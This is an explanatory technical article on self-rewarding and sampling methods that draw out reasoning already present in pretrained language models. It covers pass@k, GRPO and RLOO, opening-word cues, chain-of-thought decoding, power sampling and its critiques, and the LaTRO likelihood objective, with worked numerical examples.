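# Self-rewarding methods for drawing out reasoning already present in pretrained language models

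## What it means for a model to hold reasoning it does not use

Self-rewarding methods train a language model on scores derived from its own probabilities, the agreement among its samples, or its written judgements of its work. Researchers use them mainly to improve step-by-step reasoning. The premise is that a pretrained model can already produce good reasoning but does so too rarely, so training aims to make good reasoning its usual output. Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters working on mathematics, and there is much less evidence for conclusions about larger models or other subjects.

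A word problem from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) illustrates the premise. A shopper wants 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of the full price. Eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 come to $64. Wang and Zhou gave the problem to PaLM-2 Large, a Google language model, which by default answered only "$60". They then started the response with other openings, in the order the model ranked them by likelihood, and let the model continue. The openings ranked second, third and eighth also led to 60. The tenth led the model to work through the problem, subtracting a $16 discount from the full price of $80 to get $64.

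The model's weights were identical in every case, so the ability to solve the problem was there before any further training. The usual way of getting an answer did not draw it out. The puzzle of unused reasoning is why a model that can produce a correct solution usually produces something else, and what would make the correct solution its normal response.

A model can occasionally solve many problems that it usually fails. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on each of 1,532 competition problems. On 395 of them, the model was right at least once but no more than 25 times. Some of these failures were due to formatting, since on 146 of the 395 problems more than a quarter of the responses lacked a final answer in the required form. On the other 249, the model usually gave a final answer in that form, but the answer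 was only occasionally correct.

### How a model produces an answer

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large body of text. Instruction tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on requests paired with good responses, and it makes the model answer questions more dependably. A "base model" is the model before the training under discussion. It may be only pretrained, as PaLM-2 Large was in the glasses example, or already instruction-tuned. A rationale, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer.

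At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the same question gets the same response. The model produced "$60" this way. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated attempts differ. The temperature T controls how much they vary. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have about 0.975 and 0.025 at T = 0.6, and 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2. Samplers usually discard the least likely tokens as well. According to *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on decoding, the recommended settings for reasoning with the Qwen3 models are a temperature of 0.6 and a choice limited to the 20 most probable tokens, then to the smallest set of those whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95.

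### Counting attempts with pass@k

Three benchmarks recur throughout this research:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, each with a single numeric answer.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard school contest with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

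The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. Accuracy on GSM8K levelled off at 94–95% in the training run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained-only model with 4 billion parameters, answers 71.1% of MATH-500 problems correctly on a single sample but only about 10% of AIME problems.

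Single-sample accuracy cannot tell a problem the model never solves from one it solves now and then. For that, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The usual estimator comes from Mark Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on code-writing models. Draw n samples on a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k of the n samples, and C(n−c,k) of those picks contain only wrong answers. So:

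pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

If 2 of 16 samples are correct, the estimate of pass@8 is 1 − C(14,8)/C(16,8) = 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 0.77, while pass@1 is only 0.125. Counting subsets in this way gives an unbiased estimate. Substituting 0.125 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^8 gives 0.66, and this shortcut is too low on average.

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so it doesn't show how much the model's success rate varies from one problem to another. On 120 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base has a pass@k of 10.3% at k = 1, 31.0% at k = 16 and 61.6% at k = 256. If the model had the same 10.3% chance on every problem, pass@16 would be about 82%. The real figure is far lower because the model solves some problems often, many others only once in dozens or hundreds of attempts, and the rest never.

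A high pass@256 does not help anyone who needs one answer and cannot check it, so Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the measure to probe what a model can solve and make no claim for its practical value. A correct final answer can also be a lucky guess. They read the base model's rationales for the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved, those with accuracy above zero and below 5%, and found at least one valid rationale for 24 of 25 questions. Lucky guesses are a greater concern on AIME at large k, because blind guessing between 0 and 999 would score about 23% at k = 256.

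### Elicitation and new ability

Elicitation makes a model do more reliably what it could already do on some attempts, so pass@1 rises on problems where the base model's pass@k was already above zero. A model has gained a new ability if it solves problems that the base model does not solve at any sampling budget k tested. The definition has to include the budget because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large.

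The purest form of elicitation leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of every response from Olmo-3-7B, a pretrained-only model, as a full stop with two line breaks followed by "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. They trace the effect to the training text, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of pretraining. When they repeated a shortened version of that stage with "chicken" in place of "okay", responses that opened with "Chicken" reached 37.2% accuracy, up from 2.4% without the edit. At least in this model, some reasoning goes unused partly because careful reasoning follows certain openings in the training text, and the model does not produce those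 openings often enough.

Other cases are harder to classify. A 2025 AIME problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which yields one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B-Base failed all 16 attempts, and the same model after reinforcement learning succeeded on 15 of 16. Training may have added a new ability, but elicitation seems likelier. The base model could factor the equation and find both families, and two of its samples answered 118, the total if (0, 0) is counted twice. A model with a true success rate of 5% would also fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time, so 16 samples cannot settle the question.

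Length limits also make the distinction harder to draw, because a response that is cut off shows little about what the model can do. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only where the base model finishes all eight of its samples and gets every one wrong, then subtracts the reverse cases to correct for luck. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities at all.

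### Training on a group of samples

The standard way to make rare successes common is outcome RL, reinforcement learning that rewards a final answer checked against the truth. The model writes a group of G responses to one question, and each response i receives a reward r_i, here 1 if correct and 0 if not. The training step then moves the weights along

average over i of A_i × ∇ log π(response i | question)

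where π is the model's probability for the response and A_i is its advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Two formulas for the advantage dominate:

- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out): A_i = r_i − the average reward of the other G − 1 responses.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization): A_i = (r_i − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

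In the earlier example, 2 of the 16 samples are correct. Under RLOO, each correct response has an advantage of 1 − 1/15, or 0.93, and each wrong one has 0 − 2/15, or −0.13. GRPO gives them advantages of about 2.65 and −0.38. The rarer correct responses are, the more GRPO amplifies their advantage compared with plain subtraction. GRPO also limits the size of each update and usually penalises drift from the starting model.

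Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, why it helps to subtract an average from the reward. A baseline that does not depend on the response makes the update much less noisy without changing its expected value. The expected value stays the same because probabilities must sum to one, so a constant push on every possible response cancels out on average.

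If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. Outcome RL therefore needs at least one success to learn from a question. In a small training run on an 8-billion-parameter model, Yang found that reward raised a problem's solve rate only after the model had sampled a success on it. A graded reward avoids this limit because it can give 16 wrong responses different scores.

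### What a self-reward consumes

The advantage formulas accept any number as r_i, so self-rewarding methods keep the formulas and replace the answer check with a score from the model. The most useful way to sort these scores is by the inputs they need.

| Input | Self-reward | Score for one response |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with reference answers | Likelihood reward | Grows with the probability the model gives the reference answer after its rationale |
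| Questions alone | Majority-vote reward | 1 if the answer matches the model's most frequent answer, otherwise 0 |
| Questions alone | Confidence reward | Grows as the model's next-token predictions become more certain |
| Questions and the model's written judgement | Self-judged reward | The grade or preference the model writes when prompted to assess the response |

Likelihood rewards still require supervision, because someone has to supply the right answer to every training question, just as in outcome RL. They remove the need to write rationales, train a separate reward model or build a program that recognises equivalent answers. Descriptions of these methods can obscure the need for supervision. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Are Hidden Reasoners*, present their likelihood method, LaTRO, as requiring no external feedback, although its training set consists of question-answer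 pairs. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, classify such rewards as "beyond human evaluation" but concede, more accurately, that a separate answer for every task stays close to supervising each instance.

Reference answers can also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines a training problem about wind on a sail. The problem's label is 12.8, but the exact answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7. Of 128 samples from the base model, 57.8% gave 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% gave 12.8. A reward based on the label would therefore favor the wrong answer, while one based on a majority vote would favor the right one.

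In the glasses problem, by contrast, 60 is the majority answer among the five responses that Wang and Zhou print, so a majority vote would train the model towards the mistake. Confidence would have been a better reward there. Wang and Zhou measured the gap in probability between the top two candidates for each token of the answer, and it averaged 0.994 for the correct answer, 64, and less than 0.06 for each response that answered 60. Any self-reward works only as far as its score tracks correctness on the questions at hand.

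### Two meanings of "latent"

The word "latent" appears constantly in this literature with two technical meanings. Training data often contain a question x and an answer y but no rationale z. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity of this kind a latent variable, and write the probability of the answer as a sum over everything the model might have written on the way:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

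No one can compute the full sum, so methods sample a few rationales, each in readable text, and work with those. The other meaning of "latent reasoning" is reasoning that takes place without words in the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers. LaTRO, short for Latent Reasoning Optimization, concerns only written rationales.

### Earlier methods

Training on self-generated rationales predates the recent work on reinforcement learning. In STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner of Eric Zelikman and colleagues (2022), a model is prompted with a few worked examples and writes rationales for a set of questions. The procedure keeps the rationales that end in the reference answer, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats. When the model misses a question, it receives the answer as a hint and writes a rationale that leads to it. STaR discards wrong attempts, whereas RLOO or GRPO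 would make them less likely. Chen and colleagues object that STaR's reliance on task-specific examples limits how widely it applies.

TRICE, from Matthew Hoffman and colleagues (2023), formalised the idea statistically by treating the rationale z as a latent variable. It aims to train on rationales in proportion to p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), which favours rationales that the model was likely to write for the question x and that make the reference answer y likely. Sampling directly from that distribution is difficult, so TRICE uses a Markov chain, storing a rationale for each question and replacing it as the model produces new ones that reach the answer.

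Quiet-STaR (Zelikman et al., 2024) removed the need for question-answer pairs. The model writes short rationales at points throughout ordinary text, and training rewards a rationale when it makes the words that actually come next more probable. This is already a likelihood reward, and it works with any document because the text itself supplies the correct next words.

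## How much prompting and sampling get out of a model before any training

The measured gain from training depends on how well the evaluator used the untrained model. Wang and Zhou found that pretrained-only PaLM-2 Large scores 34.8% on GSM8K when it answers directly and 87.0% with the best mix of prompting and sampling they tried. Training that brought the model to 80% would look like a gain of 45 points over the direct answer, but the model would still score below the 87.0% baseline. The trained model's only advantage would be needing one response per question instead of ten.

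| Method (GSM8K accuracy, %) | Responses per question | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 1 | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Majority vote, no prompt | 10 | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Majority vote with the prompt | 10 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| Chain-of-thought decoding, no prompt | 10 | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Chain-of-thought decoding with the prompt, confidence summed by answer | 10 | 48.4 | 87.0 |

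### Prompts and opening words

The baseline that uses the least compute is a direct answer, with one greedy response per question. Adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", which Takeshi Kojima and colleagues introduced in 2022, still takes only one response, but a longer one. The instruction more than doubles PaLM-2 Large's score but adds less than eight points to Mistral-7B's.

The instruction "Think step by step" may work more by association than by meaning. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the text used in a late stage of pretraining and retrained Olmo-3-7B on the edited text. With the prompt "Think duck duck goose", the retrained model scored 17% on MATH-500, up from 6% without the edit. With "Think step by step", it scored 15%.

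A few-shot prompt puts several worked examples before the question, which lengthens the input but still needs only one response. It is a less clean measure of what the model could already do, because the examples can teach a procedure. Wang and Zhou found that the model mostly copied the pattern of the usual examples on Web of Lies, a puzzle about which people are telling the truth. Those examples state at every step whether each person is truthful. An evaluator who uses a few-shot prompt should therefore give the trained model the same examples.

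Fixing the first word or two of the response takes even less compute than a few-shot prompt. As the previous section described, such a cue brought Olmo-3-7B to the level of its RL-trained version on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues found their cues without reference answers. They took the 20 two-token openings the model was most likely to produce, sampled 16 responses with each opening on 30 training problems, and kept the opening whose final answers agreed most with each other. The search takes 9,600 responses and is done once per model and prompt format. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen cue came within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings. For Qwen3-14B, the search picked "Alright," and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72% to 87%.

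The cue also made Olmo's responses longer, from 4,800 tokens on average to 6,700, but the extra length doesn't fully explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues cut the responses off at equal lengths and rescored them, the cue stayed ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Some other openings produced responses twice as long as the cue's but scored lower than using no cue. "Okay" helped only when it came early, scoring 69–71% at the start of the first or second paragraph and 23–30% when inserted later, compared with 38% without a cue in that test.

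RL training raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65, so researchers who leave the cue out of a comparison can attribute to training a gain that two fixed tokens would have produced. However, Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Voting and chain-of-thought decoding

Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, samples N responses and returns the most frequent final answer:

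chosen answer = the a that maximises Σ_i 1[answer of response i = a]

Voting needs no reference answer, and the vote count can also serve as a training reward. Voting helps when the correct answer is the most common one, even if most samples are wrong. If a model is right 30% of the time and its errors are spread over dozens of answers, the correct answer will usually win. If half its samples give the same wrong answer, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

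Voting also helps recent models. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compared a single response with a vote over eight responses on LiveAoPSBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Voting raised accuracy from 21.5% to 34.1% for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, from 44.2% to 50.2% for Ministral-3-8B, and from 59.2% to 64.7% for Qwen3.5-9B.

Voting does little for a model that rarely starts to reason. Without a prompt, voting over ten samples raised PaLM-2 Large's score by only six points, because most samples began with a direct answer. Chain-of-thought decoding, from Wang and Zhou, forces the first token to vary. It applies the procedure from the glasses problem to the ten most probable first tokens and returns the response with the highest Δ. Δ is the gap in probability between the top two candidates for each token of the answer, averaged over those tokens. A more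 stable version sums Δ over all responses that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

Accuracy depends heavily on the score used to choose among the ten responses. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, greedy decoding got 44% right. Picking the most probable response got 37%, correcting that probability for length got 51%, and picking by Δ got 72%. In 88 of the 100 cases, the response with the highest Δ contained step-by-step reasoning. So Δ works partly by selecting responses that contain reasoning, and it helps less when the prompt already elicits reasoning. With the step-by-step prompt, the summed version of Δ beat plain voting by 1.7 points on PaLM-2 Large and by 9 on Mistral-7B.

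Using this method, Wang and Zhou also found that PaLM-2 Large produced correct reasoning among its top responses when a task took one or two steps, but began to fail at three or more. On arithmetic with nested brackets, it tended to calculate from left to right, ignoring the order of operations.

### Power sampling

Chain-of-thought decoding searches over first tokens. Power sampling, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, introduced for language models, searches over whole responses. Its target is the model's own distribution raised to a power α and rescaled to sum to one:

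π_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z, where Z = Σ_x′ p(x′)^α

With α = 4, a response twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This is sharpening in the literal sense, because it uses no outside information and moves probability towards responses that were already more probable.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that power sampling differs from sampling at temperature 1/α, although both raise probabilities to the power α. Low-temperature sampling normalizes at every token, so a response x has probability p(x)^α / Π_t Z_t, where each Z_t depends on the text so far. Power sampling instead divides p(x)^α by the same Z for every response.

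An example from Karan and Du, rescaled here so that its probabilities sum to one, shows the consequence. A model writes the two-letter response "ab" with probability 0.444, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.278 each. Ordinary sampling starts with "a" 44% of the time. At α = 2, low temperature reduces that to 39%, because "b" is the more likely first letter. Power sampling raises it to 56%, because "a" leads to the single most likely response. Karan and Du argue that reasoning benefits from this lookahead, since some words look plausible when written but lead only to poor continuations.

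No one can compute Z, which runs over every possible response. Karan and Du get around it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant:

1. Extend the response by a block of 192 tokens, sampling at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Accept the new text x′ in place of the old text x with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]), where q is the probability of proposing one text from the other. Z cancels out of the ratio.
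4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block.

For responses averaging 679 tokens, the procedure generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The original results on MATH-500 were as follows:

| Model (MATH-500 accuracy, %) | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
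| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Power sampling comes within four points of RL on both Qwen models, but low temperature, which needs no extra compute, accounts for 63% to 77% of the gain over ordinary sampling. Power sampling beats RL on Phi-3.5-mini, but this is weak evidence for the method because RL barely improved that model on MATH-500 and lowered its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 21.3% to 13.4%. A better argument for power sampling is that its answers stayed varied. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its pass@k was higher than the RL model's for every k above 1.

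### What the 2026 critiques found

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these samplers reach their target. As α grows, the accept-or-reject version behaves like hill climbing, accepting almost any likelier text and then getting stuck. They also examined Power-SMC, a faster version that extends many partial responses in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. In a run with 64 partial responses, the final responses came from only six distinct beginnings.

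If the samplers are searching for likely text, a plain search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested such a search on Qwen2.5-7B. It writes 16 low-temperature responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and duplicates them. The search scored 70.0% on MATH-500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone, so the power distribution does not explain the gain over low temperature.

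Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to match the power distribution more closely than the samplers do raised its score to 78.4%, three points above low-temperature sampling. The same training made the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B collapse into overly short responses. Every added token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so the power distribution favours short responses. The samplers avoid this problem only because they don't match the distribution as closely.

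Yang and colleagues found that power sampling can also make voting choose the wrong answer. Suppose three correct responses have probabilities of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, one wrong response has 0.20, and 40 other wrong answers have 0.01 each. The correct answer wins the vote, 0.40 to 0.20. At α = 4, the correct responses together have a probability of 0.41, slightly more than before, but the single wrong response rises to 0.59 and wins.

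Yang and colleagues weighted eight ordinary samples by p(x)³ to estimate the α = 4 target before voting. Scores fell below plain voting in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, Nemotron on LiveAoPSBench, the score fell by 18.5 points to 15.7%, lower than the score for a single response. Weights this steep can let one response decide the vote, because a response e⁵ times as probable as the next gets over three million times the weight. This is a strong reason not to combine power sampling and voting in this way, but it doesn't count against using power sampling to produce one response. A gentler weighting that Yang and colleagues designed beat plain voting by at most 1.5 points, so plain voting remains a sound baseline.

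### How much of an RL gain each method recovers

The studies so far used different models and settings, which makes their gains hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues put several explanations of RL's benefit through the same test. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics, after removing training problems that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023, and evaluated on the 120 problems of AIME 2022–2025. Each condition had 16 samples per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. RL raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%, and they scored each intervention on the base model by the share of that rise it recovered:

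recovery = (intervention − base) / (RL − base)

| Condition (120 AIME problems, %) | pass@1 | pass@16 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 | 0 |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.84 | 24.17 | −2 |
| "Wait" forced by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 | −59 |
| "Alright" as first word | 13.23 | 35.00 | 35 |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.74 | 36.67 | 51 |
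| RL model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 18.44 | 43.33 | 90.5 |
| RL model | 19.32 | 40.00 | 100 |

Full power sampling, with Karan and Du's settings, added 2.35 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 across three base models. Zhang and colleagues measured these gains against sampling at temperature 0.6, which is already sharpened, so they are not directly comparable with the original gains of 11 to 25 points. Karan and Du's margin over low-temperature sampling was three to eight points. On AIME the method gave no consistent gain. With Qwen3-4B-Base it matched greedy decoding on the 2025 problems but scored lower on the 2024 ones, and with Qwen3-8B-Base it scored lower on both. Among the long responses that AIME requires, it also raised the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and roughly doubled the share ending in repetition.

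The word "Alright" did better than the extra computation. It added 3.2 points, more than the spread of about two points between repeated runs of the base model. Still, 35% is much less than the near-complete recovery that Wang and colleagues report for Qwen3-14B. Their cue also matched RL on AIME 2024. They used a larger model, a different RL run and a limit of 31,744 tokens, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much of RL's gain an opening can recover.

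Most of the remaining gain comes from later token choices. Zhang and colleagues ran the base and RL models together on the same text as it was generated. They used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model as usual everywhere else. The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the procedure recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% across three pairs of models.

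The AIME problem about integer pairs from the previous section shows how one token can have such an effect. The base model had written 118, a total that counts (0, 0) twice, and would next have started a new section of its answer. The RL model supplied the token "Wait" instead, and the base model then wrote most of the check itself and corrected the total.

Zhang and colleagues found that inserting "Wait" into the base model's responses by fixed rules cut accuracy by more than half, even though the RL model uses the word 5.7 times per response and the base model only 0.3 times. Forcing it after an "Alright" opening left only 0.26% of responses correct. In the successful responses they examined, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words. The useful choices depended on what the response had already established, which a rule tied to formatting cannot take into account.

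Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found the same sparsity in four other pairs of models. RL changed the preferred token at 1–4% of positions, almost always to one of the base model's five most probable tokens. They report that using the RL model's choices at those positions reproduces its accuracy exactly. This is almost guaranteed because they used greedy decoding, so replacing every token on which the two models disagree produces the RL model's own response. Their control is more informative because random substitutes from the base model's top 20 gave no improvement, which shows that the particular token matters. Zhang and colleagues' version is a stronger test because the base model still samples the other 96% of the text.

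Borrowing tokens also preserved variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed procedure solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Only the lead over the RL model is statistically significant.

Token borrowing is accurate, but it is a diagnostic and cannot serve as a baseline, because it requires the trained model whose benefit a baseline is meant to help judge and runs both models at every token. Zhang and colleagues could use the base model's uncertainty alone to predict where the two models would diverge most, but they found no way to predict which token to write there without the RL model.

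### The baseline table

Evaluators should run every row of the table below with the same token limit, answer checker and question set, and compare trained and untrained models using equal numbers of responses. They should also report the mean number of tokens generated and the share of responses with no final answer beside each score, because token limits alone can create apparent gains, as a later section shows. The right-hand column gives Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B-Base, pooled over the four AIME years, and shows which baselines even this careful study left out.

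A vote over 16 base-model responses scores 16.7%, which closes 72% of the gap between one response from the base model and one from the RL model. But a vote over 16 RL-model responses scores 25.8%, so the RL model leads by about nine points whether both models give one response or vote over 16.

| Condition | Responses per question | AIME 2022–2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base: direct answer, greedy | 1 | not tested |
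| Base: step-by-step prompt, greedy | 1 | 11.7 |
| Base: step-by-step prompt, temperature 0.6 | 1 (average of 16) | 10.0 |
| Base: few-shot prompt | 1 | not tested |
| Base: best opening cue | 1 (average of 16) | 13.2 ("Alright") |
| Base: majority vote | 16 | 16.7 |
| Base: chain-of-thought decoding | 16 | not tested |
| Base: likeliest of several responses | 16 | not tested |
| Base: power sampling | 1, with 10 rewrites per block | 10.9 |
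| Trained: same prompt and temperature | 1 (average of 16) | 19.3 |
| Trained: majority vote | 16 | 25.8 |

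## Rewarding reasoning that makes a known answer more likely

Outcome RL rewards a rationale when the answer that follows it is right. LaTRO, which Chen and colleagues developed at Salesforce, rewards a rationale for making the reference answer probable, whether or not the model then writes that answer. One of their examples is a GSM8K question about the total number of bolts in a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white. If the model calculates 2/2 = 1 and then 2 + 1 = 3 in its rationale, "3" becomes a very likely answer, but if it uses 2 bolts of each colour and gets 4, "3" becomes unlikely. Training makes the model more likely to write rationales like the first.

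The idea is based on Chen and colleagues' finding that three models gave correct GSM8K answers a much higher probability when a rationale came first. Without a rationale, Mistral-7B gave the correct answers the lowest probability of the three, and Llama-3.1-8B gave them the highest. For any one question, the probability without a rationale is constant, so ranking rationales by the answer's probability is the same as ranking them by how much they raise it.

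### A lower bound on the answer's log-probability

Let x be the question, y the reference answer and z a rationale. Write π_θ for the model in training and π_0 for a frozen copy of it from before training. If the frozen copy writes the rationale and the model in training then answers, the log-probability of the reference answer is

log p(y | x) = log Σ_z π_0(z | x) · π_θ(y | x, z)

The sum covers every possible rationale, and most of them may be useless. The derivation therefore brings in another distribution over rationales, q, which can concentrate on the useful ones. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

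log p(y | x) = log Σ_z q(z | x) · [π_0(z | x) / q(z | x)] · π_θ(y | x, z)

The right-hand side is now the logarithm of an average under q. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). That gives the bound:

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log π_θ(y | x, z)] − KL(q ‖ π_0)

E_q is an average over rationales drawn from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/π_0) under q. It is zero when q and π_0 are identical and grows as q moves away from π_0.

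For example, suppose the frozen model writes only two rationales, each half the time, and the reference answer has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The answer's overall probability is then 0.5, and its natural log is −0.693. If q also splits evenly, the bound is −1.204. If q instead gives the better rationale probability 0.9, the average log-probability rises to −0.325, the KL term subtracts 0.368, and the bound is −0.693, equal to the true value. The best q is always proportional to π_0(z | x) · π_θ(y | x, z), which is the distribution TRICE samples with a Markov chain.

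LaTRO uses the model in training as q, so gradient steps move it towards that distribution. The objective for each question is

J(θ) = E_{z∼π_θ}[log π_θ(y | x, z)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_0)

The same weights now generate and score the rationales. The reward is the log-probability of the answer, and the usual KL term penalizes drift from the starting model.

The derivation requires β = 1, but Chen and colleagues trained with β = 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.25 on ARC-Challenge. With a penalty that small, J is no longer a bound on the quantity the derivation began with. In the two-rationale case, β = 0.05 gives J = −0.343, well above the true value of −0.693. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) also notes that the original bound concerns answers given after the *frozen* model's rationales, which nobody will use after training. Neither problem is serious, because for any β ≥ 0, J is still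 a lower bound on a more useful quantity, the log-probability that the trained model reaches the reference answer through its own reasoning. J is the average log-probability of the answer under the trained model's own rationales, minus a nonnegative penalty, and by Jensen's inequality again, that average is at most the logarithm of the average probability. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives JEPO, a close relative of LaTRO, from the same inequality.

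The choice of β changes the training target. If the answer scores stayed fixed, the ideal distribution over rationales would be proportional to π_0(z | x) · π_θ(y | x, z)^(1/β). At β = 1, the better rationale in the two-rationale case is favoured 9 to 1. At β = 0.25, the exponent is 4 and the odds are 6,561 to 1. At β = 0.05, the exponent is 20 and practically all the probability goes to the better rationale.

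The objective is also related to majority voting. Chen and colleagues prove that the share of votes an answer receives approaches the average of π_θ(y | x, z) as the number of sampled rationales grows. Raising J therefore raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the reference answer's expected vote share. Majority voting requires sampling many responses to each question, while LaTRO does the extra computation during training.

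### The two parts of the update

The weights θ affect J in two ways, through the rationales the model writes and through the probability it gives the answer afterwards. The product rule gives one term for each:

∇J = E_{z∼π_θ}[ r(z) · ∇ log π_θ(z | x) + ∇ log π_θ(y | x, z) ]

where r(z) = log π_θ(y | x, z) − β · log[π_θ(z | x) / π_0(z | x)]

The KL penalty also produces a term −β · ∇ log π_θ(z | x), but it averages to zero, as does the effect of adding the same constant to every rationale's reward.

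The rationale term, r(z) · ∇ log π_θ(z | x), is ordinary reinforcement learning. LaTRO samples several rationales per question and replaces r(z) with the RLOO advantage. The answer term, ∇ log π_θ(y | x, z), is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, with the model's own rationale as part of the input. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) splits the gradient of log-probability rewards into the same two terms.

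The table works through one step with three rationales for the same question, β = 0.05 and an answer one token long.

| | Rationale 1 | Rationale 2 | Rationale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the reference answer | −0.2 | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| The same as a probability | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Log-ratio to the starting model | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward r | −0.30 | −1.60 | −2.95 |
| Average reward of the other two | −2.275 | −1.625 | −0.95 |
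| Advantage | 1.975 | 0.025 | −2.00 |
| Push on the answer token's score | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A log-ratio of 2 means that the current model is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the starting model to write Rationale 1, so the penalty takes 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 off its reward. Rationale 3 has become less likely since training began, so the penalty term adds 0.05 to its reward. These corrections are small, since the advantages without them would be 2.10, 0 and −2.10. The update makes Rationale 1 more likely and Rationale 3 less likely, and it barely changes the probability of Rationale 2.

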